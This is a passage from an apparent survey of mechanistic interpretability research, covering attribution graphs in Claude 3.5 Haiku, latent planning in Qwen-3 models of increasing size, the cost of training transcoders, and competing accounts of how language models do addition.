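Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In the example, a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the prompt would pair with a feature at "Sally" that represents the previous word being "Aunt". Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended attribution graphs in this way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

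The number of terms grows quickly. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 feature pairs for every head and every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that a single attention pattern may be spread over several heads, in which case explaining one head at a time could be misleading.

### Inactive features

An attribution graph includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and they are active by default. When a question mentions a name that Haiku knows, other features suppress these default features, so they would be missing from a graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

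That approach works if the researcher already suspects what might be suppressed. Otherwise the search covers tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that become active when another feature is ablated, but each ablation requires another run. The graph also omits backup components that are inactive, so it doesn't show when the model could do the task in another way.

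### Circuits that hold across prompts

Some connections between features are the same for every prompt. The fixed weight from feature s to a later feature t is

V(s→t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · (the vector with which t reads)

These weights could in principle describe a circuit for a whole task, but many are spurious connections that superposition creates. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and examined their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even above the 99.9999th percentile, many positive weights linked features that were never active together.

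They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] × V(s→t)

where E is an average over text. More of the strong connections then made sense. However, this correction discards inhibition. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, the average of their product is zero, and the connection disappears. The weights were easier to read when the researchers included only features that are active on one narrow kind of problem, such as adding two numbers.

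Researchers can also look for a general circuit by comparing graphs from different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. The important features from the English prompt would therefore have been a poor guide to those from the other two.

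The roles of the features transferred better than the lists. The researchers inhibited the features for opposites and activated a group of synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The intervention took effect only at about four times the normal activation level, but that threshold was similar in all three languages.

### Larger models and other laboratories

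Haiku's complicated graphs do not show that circuits become denser as models grow. Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity of its mechanisms their most consistent finding, but they list how mechanisms change with scale as an open question. The higher number of active features in Haiku does not settle the question either, because it depends on the penalty the researchers chose.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku with a smaller model only on how far features are shared between languages. They translated paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese and measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greater in Haiku, especially between English and Chinese. This suggests that features become more general in more capable models, which might make it easier to find circuits that hold across prompts.

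The cost of a cross-layer transcoder rises steeply with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate these requirements for two open models from Google:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the two transcoders would have about 63 billion and 380 billion parameters, dozens of times as many as the models they describe. They would be this large because each feature needs a separate vector for every later layer. For Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, a transcoder of this kind with as many features as Haiku's would have about 31 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for ordinary transcoders with the same number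 of features.

These limits are flexible. Ameisen and colleagues note that code which skips inactive features could greatly reduce the computation, and that features might be able to share connections between layers. The rest of the method also works with ordinary transcoders or even neurons, though the results are somewhat less clear. The researchers found that cross-layer transcoders were at least as efficient as ordinary ones, because they need fewer features to reach the same quality.

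Researchers at other organisations have used open models to repeat and extend the work. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, published joint results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model, along with free software for tracing circuits. Outsiders can browse Anthropic's published graphs of Haiku but cannot repeat the interventions, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

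### Complete explanations or more limited aims

Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately find interpretable units and connections that hold for every input, and they acknowledge that a graph for one prompt does not achieve this. Lindsey and colleagues call the method a stepping stone and think it quite likely that they will later publish significantly different methods.

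A month after the two papers, Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should try to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Meeting that goal would require methods that work on far more than a quarter of the prompts, though they would not have to explain a model completely. Finding no problem would also have to be much stronger evidence that none exists than it was for Haiku.

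In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, after simple probes outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. In December, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems. They proposed trying simple methods first and judging each method by measurable progress on a task.

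The same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the older aim of fully understanding networks is still worth pursuing. He pointed to recent progress with models trained to have few connections.

The Haiku results partly support both sides. Researchers could find a representation of Texas and predictably change the answer, which may be enough for someone with limited aims. Probes could also detect such a representation, but only if someone guesses beforehand what to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues say that several of the mechanisms they found surprised them. For someone who wants a complete explanation, the missing attention patterns and inactive features are problems that better methods might solve. The error terms are harder to dismiss, because a larger dictionary reduces them only slowly and, in the 18-layer model, did not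 make the replacement's mechanisms more faithful.

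## Planning circuits in Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers changed such features, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. Haiku therefore seems to have chosen the rhyme first and written a line to fit it.

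Studying one model of undisclosed size cannot show at what scale planning appears. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs to look for planning in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested the 32-billion-parameter model's behavior, but did not trace its circuits because they had transcoders only for models up to 14 billion parameters.

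### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning latent when a model does it without writing the plan out. They require a representation of a future word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may meet only the first condition. A feature for "Austin" that is active at "Texas" could lead to "Austin" two tokens later, but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

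Most earlier studies of planning trained probes to predict a model's later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the output of a model that is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They tested the objection by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually did not change. A probe's success therefore does not prove that the activations it uses determine the output.

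### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In the simplest tasks, the correct next word depends on the word that will follow it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the noun is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts of this kind, of which 105 require "an". Another 360 prompts describe a subtraction, such as four of five dogs leaving, and the model must write "is" or "are" before the number that remains. A third set tests "el" and "la" before 411 Spanish nouns.

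All the models usually wrote "a" where it was right, which takes no planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, even before "accountant". Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion. On the subtraction prompts, the two smallest models failed when the right verb was "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the larger models were always right.

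The small models could subtract, but they did not use the answer in time to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, these models nearly always gave the right number, even when the verb was wrong, which produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero on prompts the model had got right, "an" became less likely where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts the model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

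A feature for "accountant" raises the logit of "an" at least partly through intermediate features. Repeating the interventions with all other features frozen produced much weaker effects, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. A model could also produce "an accountant" without planning if it treats the phrase as one long word. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of intervention worked.

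The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had a partial version of the circuit. They had many active planning features when they correctly wrote "an", but far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models rarely had any active, and the largest had many whether it succeeded or failed.

The Spanish results were weaker. Accuracy on "la" never exceeded 60%, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect, possibly because Qwen-3's Spanish is limited. Training also affects when planning appears. The base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did slightly better on "an", but only the instruction-trained models learned to write "is" reliably.

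### Rhyming couplets

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 opening lines, and each model completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. They then traced up to 100 successful couplets per model.

The larger models shared a circuit that retrieves the rhyme sound late in the second line. Features at the end of the first line represent this sound, such as "-ayed". Near the end of the second line, other features activate and direct attention back to the end of the first. Attention heads then copy the sound features forward, where they raise the logits of rhyming words.

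An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen needed separate interventions to test the attention step. Suppressing the features that mark the approaching end of the line cut rhyming from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Backward planning would also require the earlier words in the line to lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the altered and original lines and had the model finish both while still boosting the new sound. The model was about equally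 likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the altered line did not lead up to it any better than the original.

This test may miss some planning, because Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for identifying sound features missed many of them, and because a line can often end in several different words. In a few couplets, the larger models had a feature for one specific word, such as "night", that was active before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features on neutral story fragments, the largest model wrote a coherent phrase adapted to the word about 10% of the time. They think this may be evidence of planning over short phrases, but are not confident.

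| Sign of planning | Smallest model that showed it |
|---|---|
| Many planning features active when the model correctly writes "an" | 4 billion |
| Always writes "is" where it is right | 8 billion |
| Boosting a new rhyme changes the last word of the couplet | 8 billion |
| Writes "an" more than 80% of the time where it is right | 14 billion |
| The rest of the line prepares for the new rhyme | None up to 14 billion |

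### Mechanisms that small models lack

The two smallest models have almost no planning circuit for articles, so a researcher who studied only those models would not have found much of one. When writing couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model looks up the rhyme near the end of the line, but Haiku does not seem to, so generalising from the Qwen model to other language models could be misleading. If a mechanism exists only in large models, researchers have to find it there, as Lieberum and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla.

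Small models can still be a guide to tasks they can do. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for questions like the one about Dallas looks similar in Gemma 2 2B and in Claude. But they found no general planning circuit that a researcher could identify once and then look for elsewhere. The circuits for articles and couplets were different, and a model could have one kind of planning without the other.

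Size may not be the only reason for the difference between Haiku and Qwen-3. The models had different training, and the two studies used different transcoders and tests. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. Even if a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so it would have to continue from the wrong "a". If they are right, further training could produce planning circuits in a model without making it larger, but they did not test this.

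Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in these models, but they recommend watching for it as models grow, because plans that a model doesn't write out could serve a hidden goal.

### What tracing costs in open models

Once the transcoders exist, building a graph is quick. Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and attribution took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a graph for a 405-billion-parameter model would take between half an hour and an hour, assuming enough memory, which would be slow but feasible for a few important prompts.

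Training and storing the transcoders is harder. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so its transcoders have about 67 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for repeating their experiments. They say feature-circuit studies on large models are scarce because of the lack of open transcoders.

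People must then read the graphs. Hanna and Ameisen labelled only some of theirs by hand and used automatic rules to find planning and rhyme features in the rest. Such rules find only features researchers already expect, and faster attribution produces more graphs to examine.

### Cheaper training

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe free software for training cross-layer transcoders. The largest model they used it on was Llama-3.2-1B. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers took 17 hours on eight H100 chips, using 300 million tokens of text. To their knowledge, it is the first open training software to work at this scale, although open cross-layer transcoders already existed for the larger Gemma 2 2B.

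Saving the inputs and outputs of every MLP to disk avoids rerunning the language model each time training reuses them, but takes a lot of space. Draye and colleagues reduced the data for this run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing the values at lower precision and compressing them. The lower precision introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

The amount of activation data grows with the number and width of the layers. For Llama-3.1-405B, activations for the same 300 million tokens would need about 63 times as much space, or roughly 250 terabytes after compression. Researchers can avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training, but this takes more computing time. CLT-Forge also splits the features across several chips and, once few features are active, skips the inactive ones. These changes make training more practical but do not reduce the number of parameters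 in the transcoder.

### Regression in place of interventions

CircuitLasso, the regression method from Yin and colleagues, finds connections faster than EAP-IG but makes slightly more errors. On their 17 benchmark tasks, it averaged 16.3 seconds and 3.16 wrong or missing edges per circuit, compared with 49.1 seconds and 2.98 edges for EAP-IG.

The gain was larger in Gemma 2 9B, the largest model Yin and colleagues used. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for the task of predicting people's professions from short biographies without relying on their gender, while an intervention-based method took 908. The search covered features at only one layer, and neither time includes the manual work of deciding which features represented gender. The only circuit they traced through several layers of features was in GPT-2 small.

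That circuit also shows the risk of relying on correlations. It links a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same training sentences. Larger dictionaries also make two layers harder to compare, because the computation required grows with the square of the number of features. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features in each layer, which gives about 27 billion possible connections between any two layers.

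### Pruning before interpretation

Describing each feature takes time or money, so it makes sense to discard unimportant features first. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) ranks cross-layer transcoder features with a gradient estimate and keeps a fixed number per prompt. It then reconsiders features near the cutoff, because some matter mainly in combination with others. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, a feature for words beginning with "J" strengthened the effect of a later feature for first names.

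On the indirect-object task, 50 features chosen this way matched the model's output about as well as 75 chosen by the gradient estimate alone. This held in both models tested, Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Gemma 2 2B. Chen, He and Mesgarani calculate that this reduces the work of interpretation by 33%. However, the limit of 50 features applies to each prompt, and different prompts can require different features. The work for a whole task would fall by 33% only if the combined list of features shrank by the same proportion.

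The circuits were also far from complete. With 50 features, faithfulness was 0.30 in the Llama model and 0.34 in the Gemma model. With 200, it rose to 0.43 and 0.55, but there were then up to four times as many features to read. Ablating features one at a time was a poor alternative because removing a single feature often had no effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy and compensation, the same problems that make attention heads difficult to rank.

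### Automatic descriptions

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the reading of graphs in *ADAG*. Their system uses MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so there is no dictionary to train or store. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and extended the analysis to Qwen3 32B, a size that Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders did not cover. Tracing 10,000 arithmetic prompts in Llama took about six hours on four chips, or roughly nine chip-seconds per prompt.

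ADAG measures which words in the prompt activate each neuron and which possible answers the neuron promotes or suppresses. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. A language model then uses each description to predict the group's measured effects, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit. The automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, and the expert's scored 0.78. The automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the answer scored 0.81, and the expert's scored 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic system because it could submit the best of 20 attempts for each group. The same language model also wrote and scored the automatic descriptions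 of effects, so it may have done better with its own wording.

Switching off neurons in these groups changed the model's behaviour. On the Dallas question, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. In another test, a prompt led the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off 13 neurons in a group labelled as a safety response to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

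## Addition from a one-layer network to a production model

Addition is one of the few tasks that researchers have traced both in a tiny network trained only to add and in a commercial language model. Comparing the two directly tests whether a larger model uses the small model's algorithm.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting restarts from 0 at 113, as on a clock face, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it at first only memorised. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%.

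The network had learned to place each number on a circle and add angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a total of more than a full turn wraps around automatically. Because the network has coordinates instead of angles, it combines them using two trigonometric identities:

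cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP do this step. The network then scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them.

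Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The table shows the score of every candidate at two frequencies:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
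| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. Modulo 113, a single wave with k = 1 would put the right answer less than 0.002 ahead of its neighbours. The network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

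Nanda and colleagues checked this account with Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves. The matrix that converts the neurons' activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. A simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

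They then ablated everything in the neurons' activations except the ten directions, and the loss halved. Ablating the ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary, and people can say what it computes on any input. This was much easier than in a language model because the researchers could run the network on every possible input, and it had no other tasks that an ablation could damage.

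*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports the same two tests on small models that learned modular arithmetic in artificial languages. Five waves were again sufficient and necessary in each language, but this does not show that the languages shared frequencies or complete circuits.

One-layer transformers do not always learn this algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named it the "Clock" and found that networks can also learn an alternative, which they called the "Pizza". A network can also run several algorithms in parallel.

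### Waves in models trained on text

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, and a language model learns it from text along with everything else. Zhou, Fu and colleagues nevertheless found similar waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of new sums right.

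Zhou and colleagues converted the output of each layer into logits and found two kinds of contribution. Some layers favoured all numbers close to the right answer, which they call approximation. Others favoured all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by some number, such as every even number if the answer is even. They call this classification. Approximation relies on long waves, while classification relies on short ones, mainly with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers can peak at every number ending in 8.

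Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long waves, with periods above about 10.4, or the short ones. They did this in all the attention layers, all the MLPs, or both:

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs evidently supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention does most of the computation for the last digit. The errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6.

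The filters show that the model needs both kinds of wave, but they do not locate a small subgraph because they act on many layers at once. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model adds. The evidence from models without fine-tuning is weaker. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, had similar short waves when given four solved examples. Of their errors, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. Every error in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10, so Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that closed models use Fourier features too. However, a model that added column by column and sometimes failed to carry would make the same errors.

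The waves seem to come from a pre-trained model's vectors for number tokens. GPT-2 small reached only 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed vectors from the pre-trained model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether Fourier structure appears in models trained on addition from scratch. It also reports that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in functional structure. Finding waves in a frontier model's number vectors would therefore not prove that the model uses them to add.

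### The Clock in models of 6 to 8 billion parameters

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that general language models use a form of the Clock algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, which is a circle stretched out along a line. The line records the number's size, and the circle records its remainder. They combine one line with four circles:

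helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine values, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations.

Researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patching in an activation for the right one. At the best layer, the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21 (86% as much). Nine directions from principal component analysis raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal role. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

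The helix worked less well for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. The statistically chosen directions did better than the helix on these tasks, so the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

GPT-J has 28 layers. When it adds a and b, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. Patching 17 of the model's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

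Kantamneni and Tegmark also held 99% of the neurons at their average values, and GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The remaining 1% is 4,587 neurons, about nine times as many as in the whole one-layer network. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves of the four periods, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of that performance, which would mean answering about 60% of the prompts correctly.

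Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step in this account, the computation that combines the helices. They suspect that the MLPs perform it using the same identities as the one-layer network. The evidence is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, because the helix for a + b had less causal effect there. They suggest this is because Llama uses a different kind of MLP, in which one set of neurons multiplies the output of another.

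### The heuristics account

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each apply to some inputs. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using all four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300.

In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of six attention heads and all the MLPs had a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. A circuit can score close to 1 while giving a wrong answer, because the measure compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit.

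The researchers then reduced the MLPs in the second half of the model to their most important neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Each operation had its own set of neurons, although any two sets overlapped considerably. One addition neuron responded when the sum was between about 240 and 270, and raised the logits of numbers from 250 to 259. Another responded when both numbers left a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

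An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the rule covered. The candidate rules included many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so some neurons could have matched one by chance.

Knocking out neurons gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on prompts covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons the model would need to answer it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that followed other rules. With 25 of the predicted neurons removed per layer, Pythia-6.9B got almost no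 answers right.

The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail when too few rules applied, but its wrong answers had a larger number of relevant neurons, on average, than its right ones. Their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker when the model failed.

Llama 3 70B gave similar results. Its circuit also had few attention heads, all the MLPs and a small share of the neurons in the later layers, and removing the neurons predicted to matter for a prompt again sharply reduced accuracy. Both models scored 97% on addition, but on multiplication the 70-billion-parameter model scored 99% and the 8-billion-parameter model 84%. So the same type of mechanism appears in a model almost nine times as large, but these experiments don't establish that the two models use the same rules.

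### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts overlap considerably. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and both found that a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the computation. They also describe some of the same behaviour in different terms. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows one of the rules, and its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 resembles one crest of a long wave.

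A sum of waves can describe any pattern over a limited range of numbers, so finding waves does not rule out heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark make the stronger claim that four periods are enough. Their fits retained about three quarters of the performance, which supports the claim, but some neurons may follow other rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism.

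The accounts conflict over the steps between the question and the answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model first builds a single representation of the sum, which later layers read. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules that independently raise the right answer's logit. In GPT-J, patching in a nine-term helix for a + b at the last token worked better at some layers than patching in 27 statistically chosen directions. This favours a shared representation of the sum, at least in that model.

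They also disagree about how general the mechanism is. An exact algorithm should work for every pair of numbers, while a collection of rules can have gaps. GPT-J got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' sums, which used larger numbers and no instructions. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the choice of sums.

The two accounts are compatible if narrow rules carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Many neurons, each responding to certain combinations of a and b, could together produce the helix for a + b. Neither study tested this. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

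*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines the combining step more closely. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons use Fourier features to compute the sum of two numbers. The model also uses base-10 addition for questions about cyclic concepts such as months, rather than a circle the size of the cycle, like the one-layer network's circle of 113. However, the researchers had to amplify the features tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that the features alone cannot fully override the later layers.

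Both accounts mainly cover sums whose numbers are single tokens. Google's Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it must also combine the digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes further evidence that models process digits separately. Baeumel and colleagues found circuits for units, tens and hundreds even where a model reads a three-digit number as one token. In Wen and colleagues' model of ten-digit addition, answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary.

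### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues produced an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label the graph's features, they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for adding those two digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

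When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. Estimating the size of the sum makes a separate carrying step unnecessary.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature because it links a pair of digits to a memorised result. It is also active in text without a plus sign. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

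The result of a lookup can also be an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9", but other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and Haiku answers 27. The one-layer network only outputs sums, so it doesn't need to distinguish intermediate steps from final answers.

Haiku's last-digit path does modular addition, like the one-layer network, but with a modulus of 10 instead of 113. In both models, each component (a wave in the network, a path in Haiku) favours several numbers, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. Haiku's path for approximate size has no counterpart in the one-layer network, because numbers on a circle are neither large nor small. It is more like the long waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

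The last-digit paths also differ in how they combine the numbers. The one-layer network applies the same identities to every pair, while Haiku's graph has a separate feature for 6 and 9. A table with one entry per pair needs only 55 entries for single digits if order doesn't matter, but 6,441 for the numbers from 0 to 112.

This difference may partly come from the method, since a transcoder could split a smooth circular representation into separate features for each pair of digits. To find out, researchers at Anthropic would have to look for circles in Haiku's own activations.

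## Models trained to have small circuits

All the circuits described so far come from models that were not designed to be easy to analyze, or from tiny networks trained on a single task. Another approach is to train a language model so that its circuits are easy to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero.

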